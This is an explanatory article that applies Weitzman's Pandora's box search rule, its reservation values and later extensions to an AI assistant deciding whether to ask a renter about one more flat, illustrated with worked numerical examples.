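# Using the Pandora's box rule to decide when an assistant should ask a person about one more option

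## Pandora's box and the decision to ask about one more option

An AI assistant that chooses on a person's behalf must repeatedly decide whether to ask the person about one more option or recommend the best one found so far. Another question may turn up something better, but it takes the person's time and patience. Economists call this trade-off the Pandora's box problem, a model of search in which the searcher pays to look inside each option and can keep only one. The economist Martin Weitzman published an exact solution in 1979 that is simple enough to apply by hand.

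One example is an assistant that is helping someone find a flat to rent. People already use software this way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, includes a demonstration of apartment hunting. Renters can describe what they need in ChatGPT, compare the results and book a tour, according to *OpenAI Features Apartments.com in GPT-6 Astra Apartment-Hunting Demo* (2026), a press release from CoStar Group, which owns Apartments.com.

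Suppose the person has looked at one flat and would take it, and the assistant has found two more that the person has not seen. The assistant can send one of them and ask how good it would be, or recommend the flat the person already knows. A *candidate* is any flat the assistant might recommend. The *incumbent* is the best candidate found so far, which the assistant would recommend if it stopped now. The *question cost* is the time, effort and annoyance that one question causes the person, measured in the same units as the value of the final choice.

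### Weitzman's model

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. She knows the probability distribution of each reward, and the rewards are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She pays a fee to open a box and then learns exactly what is inside. She may open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes. When she stops, she keeps only the largest reward she has found, or a fallback reward that was available from the start if that is larger. She aims to maximize the expected value of the reward she keeps minus all the fees she pays.

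The boxes are the flats the person has not yet seen. Opening one means asking about it, and the fee is the question cost. The distribution is the assistant's estimate, before it asks, of what the flat might be worth to this person and how likely each value is. The flat the person already likes is the fallback reward, and the person will rent only one flat, however many the assistant asks about. Weitzman also let each box take time to open and discounted later rewards. Questions about flats take only minutes, so this version can leave out the delays.

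Let the bother of answering any one question be 1 unit, and measure the value of each flat in the same units. The incumbent is worth 10. Flat 1 is large but sits above a bar. There is an even chance that the person does not mind the noise, which would make the flat worth 14; otherwise it is worth 0. Flat 2 has a roof terrace and five flights of stairs. The assistant gives it a one-in-five chance of being worth 18; otherwise it is worth 0. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses the same numbers in an example with boxes instead of flats.

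Asking about either flat is better than stopping, even though flat 1 is worth 7 on average and flat 2 only 3.6, both well below the incumbent's 10. The incumbent remains available while the assistant asks about other flats. If the person dislikes flat 1, they still have the flat worth 10 and have lost one unit of patience. Asking about flat 1 and then stopping therefore yields 14 half the time and 10 half the time, minus 1, which comes to 11. The same calculation for flat 2 gives 10.6. The assistant still has to decide which flat to ask about first.

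One could settle that by brute force, using a recursion that Weitzman wrote down. It finds the best plan for each single closed box, given every possible value of the best option found so far, then does the same for every pair of boxes, every three, and so on. This takes a minute with two flats, but with twenty there are about a million sets of unseen flats to work through.

### The reservation value and the two rules

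Weitzman's solution replaces all of this with one number per candidate, its *reservation value*. (He called it the reservation price, and Scully and Terenin call it the Gittins index, after a more general theory that covers it.) Imagine that the incumbent were worth some amount z. If the assistant asks about a candidate of unknown value X and then stops, the person gains X − z when the candidate is better and nothing when it is worse. The reservation value is the z at which this gain, on average, exactly pays for the question:

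E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

Here c is the question cost and E is the average over all possible values of X. The left side shrinks as z grows, because a better incumbent is harder to improve on, so the equation has exactly one solution for any positive cost.

*Pandora's rule* has two parts. The selection rule is to ask next about the candidate with the highest reservation value. The stopping rule is to stop once the incumbent is worth more than every remaining candidate's reservation value. If the incumbent's value equals the highest remaining reservation value, asking and stopping are equally good.

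For flat 1 the equation is ½ × (14 − z) = 1, so z = 12. For flat 2 it is ⅕ × (18 − z) = 1, so z = 13. Both exceed 10, so the assistant should ask, starting with flat 2. Weitzman gave a shortcut for candidates like these, which are worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise. Their reservation value is R − c/p. For flat 2, c/p is 5. If the assistant had an endless supply of flats like it, finding one worth 18 would take five questions on average, at 1 each, so searching among them would be worth 18 − 5 = 13.

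Each candidate's reservation value depends on that candidate alone, so adding a third flat to the list leaves the first two values at 12 and 13. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) point out in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* that the searcher can therefore fix the whole order before opening anything, and only the moment of stopping depends on what turns up. This makes the assistant's plan much simpler, since the best choice of which flat to ask about next could in principle have depended on the earlier answers.

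### Why the long shot can come first

A candidate's low values hardly matter in the equation, because max(X − z, 0) is zero whenever X is below z, no matter how far below. Suppose flat 1 were worth 14 or 11 instead of 14 or 0. It would now be certain to beat the incumbent, but its reservation value would still be 12, and the assistant should still ask about flat 2 first. The expected result would rise from 11.4 to 11.8 because the bad outcome is less bad.

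Weitzman explains that Pandora can open a box later if she needs it, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search. Spreading out a candidate's possible values while keeping their average fixed therefore never lowers its reservation value and often raises it. Suppose three flats are each worth 7 on average, with a question cost of 1. A flat worth exactly 7 has a reservation value of 6. One that is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0 has a reservation value of 12, and one with a ¼ chance of being worth 28, and otherwise worth 0, has a reservation value of 24.

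Comparing both orders across the four possible outcomes shows how much the order matters in the running example. In either order, the assistant stops after a good answer and asks about the other flat after a bad one. It stops because a good answer, whether 14 or 18, exceeds the remaining flat's reservation value.

| What the person would think | Probability | Flat 1 first | Flat 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
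| Both flats are good | 0.1 | 14 − 1 = 13 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| Only flat 1 is good | 0.4 | 14 − 1 = 13 | 14 − 2 = 12 |
| Only flat 2 is good | 0.1 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| Neither is good | 0.4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Average | | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Starting with flat 2 is better by 0.1. Most of the advantage comes from the top row, where an assistant that starts with flat 1 hears "14", rightly stops, and never learns that the person would have loved the roof terrace. The better order takes more questions on average (1.8 against 1.5) but ends with a better flat (13.2 against 12.8, before deducting for questions). So the chance of finding a good flat early and stopping does not fully explain why this order is better.

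*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016), a paper about auctions, gives a short proof of a limit on how well any strategy can do. In the proof, an outsider offers to bear the cost of asking about a flat. In return, if the person takes that flat and it is worth more than its reservation value, the outsider collects the excess. The reservation value is defined so that the expected excess equals the cost of asking, so the bargain is fair provided that the person always takes the flat when there is an excess to collect. The assistant can then act as if questions were free and each flat were worth its capped value, which is the smaller of its true value and its reservation value. If the assistant ever asks about a flat, finds that it is worth more than its reservation value and then recommends a different one, it does worse than the bargain, because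 the cost of asking was incurred and the excess was lost. Hence no strategy can average more than the expected highest capped value.

Pandora's rule reaches that ceiling. When a flat turns out to be worth more than its reservation value, it also beats the reservation values of all the remaining flats, which are no higher, so the assistant stops and recommends it. The flat it ends with always has the highest capped value. In the example, flat 2 is capped at 13 and flat 1 at 12, so the ceiling is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.4. The other order falls 0.1 short because when both flats are good, which happens one time in ten, the assistant that starts with flat 1 ends up with a capped value of 12 instead of 13.

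In Weitzman's own example, a firm can develop a safe technology that costs 15 and will save 100 or 55 with equal chance, or a speculative one that costs 20 and will save 240 with chance 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safe project costs less, saves more on average, has a better worst case, and varies less. Beyhaghi and Cai omit the delays in Weitzman's version and get reservation values of 70 for the safe project and 140 for the speculative one. Starting with the speculative project yields 78 on average after costs, compared with 75 for starting with the safe one.

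A candidate lower in the order can be more valuable to have on the list than one above it. Removing flat 1 lowers the result the assistant can expect by 0.8, to 10.6, while removing flat 2 lowers it by 0.4, to 11. If the person will put up with only one question, the assistant should therefore ask about flat 1. Weitzman noted that when Pandora may open only some of the boxes, she first has to work out which ones belong on her list, and that the rule gives the right order only within that list. An assistant with a hard cap on questions likewise has to choose which candidates to ask about before it uses the rule to order them.

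### The one-step test

Most builders of assistants would probably start by estimating what the next question is worth, which is simpler than working out reservation values. The *expected value of information* of a question is how much the assistant expects the answer to improve the final choice, before subtracting the question cost. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for assistants built on language models, following decision theory from the 1960s. For each possible answer, the assistant calculates the value of the best choice it could then make. It averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, and subtracts the value of the best choice available now. The paper's assistant asks the question whose expected value of information exceeds its cost by the most. When no question is worth its cost, the assistant stops and acts; this stopping condition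 is the *one-step test*.

Dong and colleagues found that this policy matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. None of these alternatives ordered its questions by reservation value, so the results support weighing a question's value against the burden of asking it, but they don't show whether the assistant asked its questions in the best order.

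In Weitzman's model, the best choice before the person answers is the incumbent, worth y, and afterwards it is whichever is larger, X or y. The expected value of information is therefore E[max(X − y, 0)], which is the left side of the reservation value equation with the actual incumbent in place of the hypothetical one. For the two flats, the calculation is as follows.

| Incumbent worth | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | At a question cost of 1 |
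|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | Either question is worth asking |
| 12 | 1 | 1.2 | Flat 1 breaks even, flat 2 is worth asking about |
| 13 | 0.5 | 1 | Flat 2 breaks even, so stop |
| 14 | 0 | 0.8 | Stop |

For any candidate, as for each flat, the expected value of information equals the cost of asking when the incumbent equals the candidate's reservation value. That expected value falls as the incumbent improves, so asking is not worth the cost exactly when the incumbent is at or above the reservation value. Because this holds for every remaining candidate, the two stopping conditions are equivalent. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalence this way for a family of methods that search for good settings in expensive experiments.

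Looking one question ahead is enough because, in this model, two questions cannot be worth asking together if neither is worth asking alone. Weitzman's proof shows why. Once the incumbent beats every remaining reservation value, another answer can only raise the incumbent or leave it unchanged, and it does not affect the other candidates' reservation values. The assistant would therefore want to stop after that answer, whatever it was. Any longer plan thus reduces to asking exactly one more question, and by the one-step test no single question is worth asking. Conversely, if some question is worth asking on its own, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping now.

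Given the same incumbent and the same remaining candidates, an assistant that always picks the largest one-step gain and an assistant that follows Pandora's rule always agree on whether to stop, but they can disagree on which flat to ask about next. With the incumbent at 10, the net gain from one more question is 1 for flat 1 and 0.6 for flat 2, so the assistant that picks the largest one-step gain starts with flat 1 and collects 11.3. The two assistants can also ask different numbers of questions, because they hear different answers.

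A loss of 0.1 is small compared with the 1.4 that the assistant can gain over stopping at once, but Scully and Terenin point to a counterexample by Singla in which the gap between the one-step order and the best order grows without limit. A builder who already computes the expected value of information can keep the one-step test for stopping, and only needs to solve one extra equation per candidate to get the order right.

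### What the model assumes about answers

Weitzman described many of his assumptions as unrealistic and offered the rule partly as a rough planning guide. People who answer questions about flats may not meet these assumptions, which hold for the boxes by definition. Seven of the assumptions matter for an assistant.

- Answers are cardinal. The person can place a flat on the same scale as the incumbent and the question cost ("worth 14"), and does more than say which of two flats they prefer.
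- Answers contain no error. The value the person states is the value they would get from living there.
- One answer reveals everything. After a single question the assistant has nothing left to learn about that flat.
- The values are independent. Hearing that the person dislikes flat 1 leaves the assistant's estimate for flat 2 unchanged, and Weitzman expected that without this the best strategy could become very complicated.
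- Inspection is required. The assistant may recommend a flat only after asking about it.
- Values are stable. A flat is worth the same to the person whenever the assistant asks and whatever other flats they have seen by then.
- The assistant knows each question cost in advance and the cost stays fixed, although Weitzman noted that an average will do for costs that vary independently of everything else.

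## Estimating the two inputs: how good a candidate might be and what a question costs

Weitzman took the distribution of each reward and the cost of opening each box as known. An assistant has to estimate both, and a modest error can reverse its advice. Suppose the assistant assumed that flat 2, the one with the roof terrace, had a one-in-five chance of being worth 18, but the true chance is one in ten. Its reservation value is then 18 − 1/0.1 = 8, not 13. That is below the incumbent's value of 10, so flat 2 does not justify a question, although the assistant would have asked about it first. If flat 2 were the only flat left, the assistant should stop. If flat 1 is also on the list, the assistant should ask about flat 1 and then stop, whatever the answer.

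If an assistant thinks a candidate has a one in five chance of being good when the true chance is one in ten, it will ask when it shouldn't and average 10.7 after the cost of asking, instead of 11. If it makes the opposite mistake, it won't ask and will get 11 instead of an average of 11.4.

### Where the value distribution comes from

The person's own past choices are the most direct evidence. Suppose the renter has reacted to twenty flats on high floors without a lift and loved four. That suggests a one in five chance of loving another, but with twenty cases the standard error is about 0.09, so one in ten remains quite possible. Flat 2 breaks even at a chance of one in eight, where its reservation value equals the incumbent's 10. It takes about 114 reactions for the gap between one in five and one in eight to equal two standard errors, and most renters will never give that many.

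Data from similar users can supply the numbers, but it is biased. People who looked at fifth-floor walk-ups mostly chose to, so those who hate stairs are missing from the data. A common compromise is to start from the group's rate and move towards the person's own rate as their record grows. If one in ten similar renters loved such flats, and the builder gives that rate the weight of twenty reactions, it counts as 2 out of 20. Adding this renter's own 4 out of 20 gives 6 out of 40, or 0.15. Flat 2's reservation value is then 11.3.

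A language model can read the listing and the person's messages and estimate how likely each value is, even for a kind of flat that nobody in the data has rated. The builder should check these estimates against real answers. One way is to collect all the flats that the model gave about a one-in-five chance of being excellent, work out what fraction of them people found excellent, and use that fraction in place of the model's estimate. The builder should check these probabilities as well as the average value, because flats with the same average can have very different reservation values.

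If the assistant cannot decide between two distributions, it should average them and then compute one reservation value. Suppose flat 2's chance is equally likely to be one in ten or three in ten. The average is one in five, which gives a reservation value of 13. Averaging the two reservation values, 8 and 14.7, would give 11.3 and wrongly put flat 2 behind flat 1.

### Why errors in the upper tail do the most harm

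Raising z slightly in the reservation value equation lowers the expected gain by that amount times the probability that X exceeds z. So if the assistant overstates the expected gain a little, it overstates the reservation value by that error divided by P(X > z). This probability is ½ for flat 1 and ⅕ for flat 2, so the error is multiplied by two for flat 1 and by five for flat 2. An error confined to values of X below z doesn't change the reservation value. This is a problem for long shots, which are often near the top of the order but whose good outcomes are rare in any data.

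Ordering candidates by reservation value also puts the most overrated ones first. If twenty flats all have a true reservation value of 13, the assistant will ask first about those whose chances it has overestimated. The builder can detect these errors, because people say no more often than the assistant predicted. But a flat that the assistant underrates stays at the bottom of the list, so the assistant never gets the answer that would correct its estimate. A builder who wants well-calibrated estimates therefore has to make the assistant occasionally ask about low-ranked candidates, even though this takes more of people's time.

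### Putting cost and value in one unit

The equation sets an expected gain equal to a cost, so both need the same unit. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, discuss this for the statistical problem of finding the best of several options from noisy data. An analyst can fix a budget, such as three questions, and choose as well as possible within it, or fix a precision, such as 95% confidence, and reach it at the lowest sampling cost. They argue for instead minimizing the sum of the sampling cost and the expected loss from a wrong choice. The amount of sampling then depends on how much an observation costs and how much a wrong choice would lose, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether 95% is right both when an observation costs $0.0001 and when it costs $100,000. The shared unit doesn't have to be money. In a clinical trial, it could be the number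 of patients who receive the worse treatment, during the trial or because of its result.

What the assistant does about the two flats depends on how it converts bother into units of value. Their reservation values are 14 − 2c and 18 − 5c, where c is the cost of a question.

| Question cost | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Advice with an incumbent worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 15.5 | Ask about flat 2 first |
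| 1 | 12 | 13 | Ask about flat 2 first |
| 1.5 | 11 | 10.5 | Ask about flat 1 first |
| 1.8 | 10.4 | 9 | Ask about flat 1 only |
| 2.5 | 9 | 5.5 | Stop |

The order switches at a cost of 1.33, and above 2 no question is worth asking. A builder therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the cost falls in.

The simplest way to set the rate is to price the person's time. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, paid its participants £12 an hour, so a one-minute question would cost 20p. Suppose the renter would pay £20 a month more for flat 2 at its best than for the incumbent. That gap of 8 units is then worth £240 over a year's lease, so one unit is worth £30 and the question costs less than 0.01 units. At that cost, the assistant should ask about almost any flat that might beat the incumbent. If time were the only cost, the running example's cost of 1 would fit a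 question that takes two and a half hours, such as one that requires a viewing, or a much smaller decision, such as where to eat. But this calculation leaves out irritation and lost concentration, which may be most of the cost of a short question.

Willingness to pay can be used to estimate what a question costs a person. In *PRISM-X*, participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. One assistant was chosen at random, and participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide got access at that price. The bid did not affect the price, so participants did best by bidding honestly. The study priced whole assistants, but a builder could collect bids on two versions that differ only in how many questions they ask, then divide the difference in bids by the difference in the number of questions. The difference in bids would probably be small,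 so measuring it would take many participants.

The third method is to observe how many people give up. A builder can add a question for randomly chosen users and count how many more of them leave. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 people to versions of a web survey, some with follow-up questions from a chatbot. The follow-ups drew more detailed answers, at a slight cost to the respondents' experience. The researchers allowed at most one follow-up per question, because earlier work suggested that too many could lead more people not to respond. Weitzman's model has room for people who leave. In a footnote, he allows for a chance that opening a box causes an accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If a question makes the person quit with probability q, the equation becomes

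(1 − q) × E[max(X − z, 0)] − qz = c

If q is 2% and c is still 1, the reservation values are 11.5 for flat 1 and 11.7 for flat 2, so flat 2 comes first. At 3% they fall to 11.2 and 11.1, and flat 1 comes first. These figures assume that someone who quits ends up with nothing. A renter who could still take the incumbent would lose far less. Survey respondents lose little by leaving, so they may quit more readily than someone who needs a home.

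### What studies have measured

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the measurement closest to the running example. The researchers gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included finding a flat in Chicago. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation immediately. Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort, and their average effort rating was 2.8 out of 7. They rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10 and were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half.

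People who had answered questions also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, 55 seconds on average compared with 81 in the other group. Subtracting all 26 seconds from the question cost would overstate the saving, because some of that time was checking they should have done. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, and people who had answered questions accepted 52% of these unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. The low effort ratings also come from paid participants who had set the time aside, and the study did not analyse how long they took to answer.

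The burden depends on more than the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between a user and an AI agent. In half the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions, and the annotators judged the one whose questions were less worth asking to be more tiring. A score for the questions' worth predicted these judgments about as well as the full measure of attention cost, which also counted reading effort. Effort alone did worse at predicting overall burden, by 17.7 percentage points. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so this is evidence about how tiring the questions looked. If the same holds for people who answer the questions, a long shot like flat 2 should carry a higher question cost, since four times in five the person will wonder why the assistant sent it. Raising flat 2's cost to 1.5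 while keeping flat 1's at 1 puts flat 1 first, at 12 against 10.5.

Timing also matters. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional programmers who worked for five working days with an assistant that made unprompted suggestions. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they committed a finished piece of code. They engaged with 31% of the suggestions that came after an AI edit they had just declined, and dismissed 62%. These rates stayed steady over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so the steadiness may partly reflect who stayed. People might respond differently to questions about their preferences than to suggestions about code.

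Resuming work after an interruption can cost much more than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues for recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture or security. At £12 an hour, that recovery time costs £2 to £12, compared with 20p for the minute spent answering. A renter browsing flats presumably recovers faster.

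Other recent work has assumed the cost or left it out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) usefully separates the cost of notifying a person from the cost of the time they take to answer, but the modeller chooses both. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer falls with delay. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, compared with 0.40 for agents that never learned it. The advantage had disappeared by 70% of the way through. The experimenters inserted the answers themselves, and a simulated user supplied them in a companion test, so the study doesn't measure the burden of answering on a person.

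### Costs that vary, rise or come in lumps

If the cost of a question varies at random and independently of everything else, the assistant can use the mean cost in Pandora's rule, as Weitzman noted. For example, if a question costs 0.5 four times in five and 3 otherwise, the mean is 1 and the reservation values remain 12 and 13. This works only if the assistant can't tell beforehand which cost it will face. If it can see from a calendar that the person is in a meeting, it knows the cost is 3. Both reservation values then fall below 10, so it should not ask now.

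Some questions also get no usable answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks levelled off as agents asked more questions, while the share of questions the user could answer fell. An unanswerable question costs as much as any other, so the risk of getting no answer has the same effect as a lower chance of success. If flat 2's listing has so little detail that the person can judge the flat only four times in five, its reservation value drops from 13 to 11.75, just below flat 1's.

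Fatigue is a bigger problem, because it makes the cost of a question depend on how many came before it. Suppose the first question costs 1 and the second costs 2. An assistant that computes reservation values from the current cost starts with flat 2. If the answer is no, asking about flat 1 next only breaks even, so this order averages 10.6, compared with 11 for starting with flat 1 and then stopping.

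Because fatigue makes later questions more burdensome, the rule no longer guarantees the best order for asking them, but the one-step test still correctly identifies when to stop. If no question is worth asking now, none will be worth asking later, when the best option found so far is at least as good and each question is a greater burden.

A fixed cost per interruption instead makes the first question in a conversation cost more than later ones, and the one-step test then fails. Suppose each interruption costs 1.75 and each answer costs 0.5. The first question costs 2.25, which is more than the expected gain of 2 from flat 1 or 1.6 from flat 2, so an assistant using the test doesn't ask. But once it has interrupted the person, it can ask about both flats at 0.5 each. Following Pandora's rule then yields 12.3 on average, or 10.55 after subtracting the cost of the interruption, which is still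 better than the incumbent. The assistant should therefore apply the rule using only the cost of answering, calculate the expected value of the whole conversation, and interrupt only if that exceeds the value of the incumbent by more than the cost of interrupting.

### Several candidates in one message

If the person goes back to other things after each reply, every new message interrupts them again. Sending several flats together avoids this, but the person then has to judge all of them, even when the first would have been good enough. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off. The searcher opens boxes in batches of limited size, pays a setup cost for each batch plus a fee for each box, and sees all the rewards in a batch at once. Everything else is as in Weitzman's model. Without a setup cost, batching has no advantage, because the searcher could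 open the same boxes one at a time.

Suppose each interruption costs 0.5 and judging each flat costs another 0.5, so a message about one flat costs 1 as before. The incumbent is worth 10, and the assistant has either three flats just like flat 1 or three just like flat 2.

| Candidates | Messages needed on average, one flat each | Result with separate messages | Result with one message |
|---|---|---|---|
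| Three like flat 1 | 1.75 | 11.75 | 11.5 |
| Three like flat 2 | 2.44 | 11.46 | 11.90 |

Separate messages are better for flats like flat 1, because the first message ends the search half the time. One message is better for long shots like flat 2, because the assistant would probably have to send most of the separate messages anyway. For flats like flat 1, one message would be better only if interrupting the person were more than 1.67 times as burdensome as judging a flat. The threshold for flats like flat 2 is 0.39 times. If the person is still in the conversation after replying, the next question interrupts nothing, so the assistant should ask about one flat at a time.

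When candidates are of different kinds, it is hard to decide which to batch together. Dughmi and colleagues show that the obvious method, ranking them by reservation value and grouping neighbours, can fail completely. In their example, a batch holds at most two boxes and costs 10 to set up. Box A has a one-in-ten chance of containing 100, box B always contains 9, and each costs 1 to open. Neither is worth a batch of its own, but the better of the two is worth 18.1 on average, and a batch of both costs 12. A third box always contains 100 but costs 91 to open, which places it between A and B in the ranking. The only profitable batch is still A with B, but they are no longer neighbours, so every batch of neighbours loses money.

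They also prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard whenever batches can hold three or more boxes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An assistant with ten candidates and room for three in a message has only 175 possible first messages, so a computer can work through the plans. For longer lists, the searcher can fix the batches in advance, treat each as a single box and apply Pandora's rule to them. Some fixed set of batches always achieves at least half of what the best flexible plan achieves, although the proof gives no way to find it. In the example that Dughmi and colleagues work through, fixing the batches reduces the value achieved by only about 2%, from 2.28 to 2.232.

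### When the distribution itself is in doubt

An assistant may have no past choices to learn from and no reason to trust a model's estimates. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) consider a searcher who knows only that each box contains either a prize of known size or nothing. She minimizes her maximum regret, where regret is the gap between her result and that of someone who knew from the start where the prizes were.

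For flat 2 alone, a good answer would improve on the incumbent by 8, and asking costs 1. Suppose the assistant asks with probability α. If the flat is bad, its expected regret is α, because asking wastes 1. If the flat is good, its expected regret is 7(1 − α), because not asking misses a net gain of 7. The maximum expected regret is smallest when these two are equal, at α = ⅞. For a prize u and a cost c, the assistant should ask with probability (u − c)/u.

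With several boxes, the worst case is a single prize in one of them. Under this worst-case belief, the searcher still follows the selection rule and opens boxes in order of their chance of success per unit of cost. The box-by-box stopping rule no longer holds, because each empty box makes it more likely that the prize is in one of the others. It can therefore make sense to open a box that would not be worth opening on its own.

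If every box costs the same amount c, the searcher should not start if u is at most (n + 1)c/2, where n is the number of boxes. If u is larger, she starts with some probability and, once she starts, continues until she finds the prize or runs out of boxes. Auster and Che also solve a milder case, in which the boxes succeed independently, all with the same unknown probability. If each flat might improve on the incumbent by 8 and each question costs 1, the probability of asking the first question is as follows.

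| Number of similar flats | Any distribution possible | Same unknown chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.60 |

In Weitzman's model an extra candidate never hurts, because the searcher can ignore it. Here it adds another place where the prize might be, which gives the searcher another way to look in the wrong place. Auster and Che conclude that the lack of guidance about where to begin deters the searcher, and that recommendations can help. Even a rough ranking of the flats would therefore be useful.

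Giving up on twenty promising flats is still odd advice for most assistants. It comes from treating every distribution as possible, but even a little data rules many of them out. A builder can apply the same reasoning to the range that remains. Suppose flat 2 is the only flat left, and its chance of being worth 18 is between one in ten and one in five. Asking about it loses at most 0.2 on average, while stopping forgoes up to 0.6, so the assistant should ask.

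## When the assistant may recommend a candidate without asking about it

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before she can keep what is in it, but an assistant can usually recommend a flat that the person has never commented on. Suppose the best flat so far is worth 10, a question costs 1, and a new flat is equally likely to be worth 16 or 9. The new flat's reservation value is 14, because ½ × (16 − 14) = 1. This is more than 10, so an assistant following Pandora's rule asks about the new flat. The person then either gets the 16 or keeps the 10, which averages 13, or 12 after the cost of the question. But the new flat is worth 12.5 on average, so the assistant does better to recommend it without asking.

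Recommending the flat without asking is at least as good as asking, whether the flat turns out good or bad. If it is good, the person gets 16 instead of 16 minus the cost of a question. If it is bad, they get 9, the same as if they had answered a question and kept the incumbent.

Pandora's rule goes wrong because it compares asking with keeping the incumbent. Asking raises the average from 10 to 13, but the assistant can get 2.5 of that gain by recommending the candidate without asking. The answer adds only 0.5, by sparing the person a drop from 10 to 9 half the time. The assistant should measure a question's expected value of information against the best recommendation it could make now, including candidates it has never asked about. Dong and colleagues' definition already does this by subtracting the value of the best choice currently available. The shortcut E[max(X − y, 0)], where y is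 the incumbent's value, is safe only when no unasked candidate has an average above y. Flats 1 and 2 both average less than their incumbent, so the earlier results for them still hold.

### A second cutoff

The economist Laura Doval worked out what changes when inspection is optional. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, gives each candidate a second number, the *backup value*. This is the incumbent value z at which asking about the candidate and taking it unasked are equally good:

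E[max(z − X, 0)] = c

The left side is what the person gains, on average, from finding out that the candidate is worse than the incumbent. For the new flat, ½ × (z − 9) = 1, so the backup value is 11. When only one candidate is left, the two cutoffs determine what the assistant should do.

| Incumbent worth | Best recommendation without asking | Value of the answer | At a question cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
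| 10 | 12.5 (new flat) | 0.5 | Recommend the new flat unasked |
| 11 | 12.5 (new flat) | 1 | Asking breaks even |
| 12.5 | 12.5 (either) | 1.75 | Ask |
| 14 | 14 (incumbent) | 1 | Asking breaks even |
| 15 | 15 (incumbent) | 0.5 | Keep the incumbent |

The answer is worth most when the incumbent's value equals the new flat's average, because the assistant then has no reason to prefer either. If the burden of asking exceeds 1.75, the assistant should never ask about this flat, whatever the incumbent's value. Raising the incumbent's value from 10 to 12 makes a question worthwhile here, whereas in Weitzman's model a better incumbent only weakens the case for asking.

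An assistant that may recommend a candidate without asking needs good estimates of the candidate's low values as well as its high ones. Suppose the new flat would be worth 5 instead of 9 if the person disliked it. Its reservation value is still 14, but its backup value falls to 7 and its average to 10.5, so the assistant should ask, which gives an expected value of 12. An assistant that overlooked how bad the flat could be would recommend it without asking and lose 1.5 on average.

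### Two schools

When there is more than one candidate, optional inspection can change the order of the questions as well as when they stop. In Doval's example, a student has offers from two schools and can visit either before choosing, at a cost of 0.25 per visit. Not going to school is worth 0. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. School B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. A's reservation value is 4 and its backup value is 2. B's are 2.5 and 0.5, so A looks better both to visit and to accept unseen.

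| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accept A without any visit | 2.5 |
| Pandora's rule: visit A, then B unless A is worth 5 | 2.5625 |
| Visit B, then A in every case | 2.5 |
| Visit B, then visit A only if B is worth 3; otherwise accept A unseen | 2.625 |

The last plan is the best. If B turns out to be worthless, the student will go to A regardless of what a visit would show, so there is no reason to visit A. If B is worth 3, the student needs to know whether A is worth 5. A student who visits A first can no longer accept A unseen, and B is too risky to accept unseen instead.

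The one-step test fails here, even when the student measures each visit against accepting A unseen. Visiting B is worth 0.25, exactly its cost, and visiting A is worth 0.125. Neither visit is worth more than it costs, so the student would stop and accept A, losing 0.125 compared with the best plan. The test doesn't account for the fact that finding a good B raises the value of visiting A from 0.125 to 0.5. In Weitzman's model, no answer can make another question more valuable. The test still errs only by asking too little, because whenever it favours asking, asking once and then choosing already beats choosing now.

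Doval adds a third school, C, to show that the best order can depend on the answers. C has a 5% chance of being worth 10, and the student should visit it first. If C turns out to be worthless, B comes next, as before, but if C has a middling value, A comes next. With Doval's middling value of 1.5, the two orders tie at 2.625, while with a value of 2, visiting A next is strictly better, at 2.6875 against 2.625. Under Pandora's rule, an assistant can always set the order of its questions in advance, but here it can't.

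### Why one number per candidate is not enough

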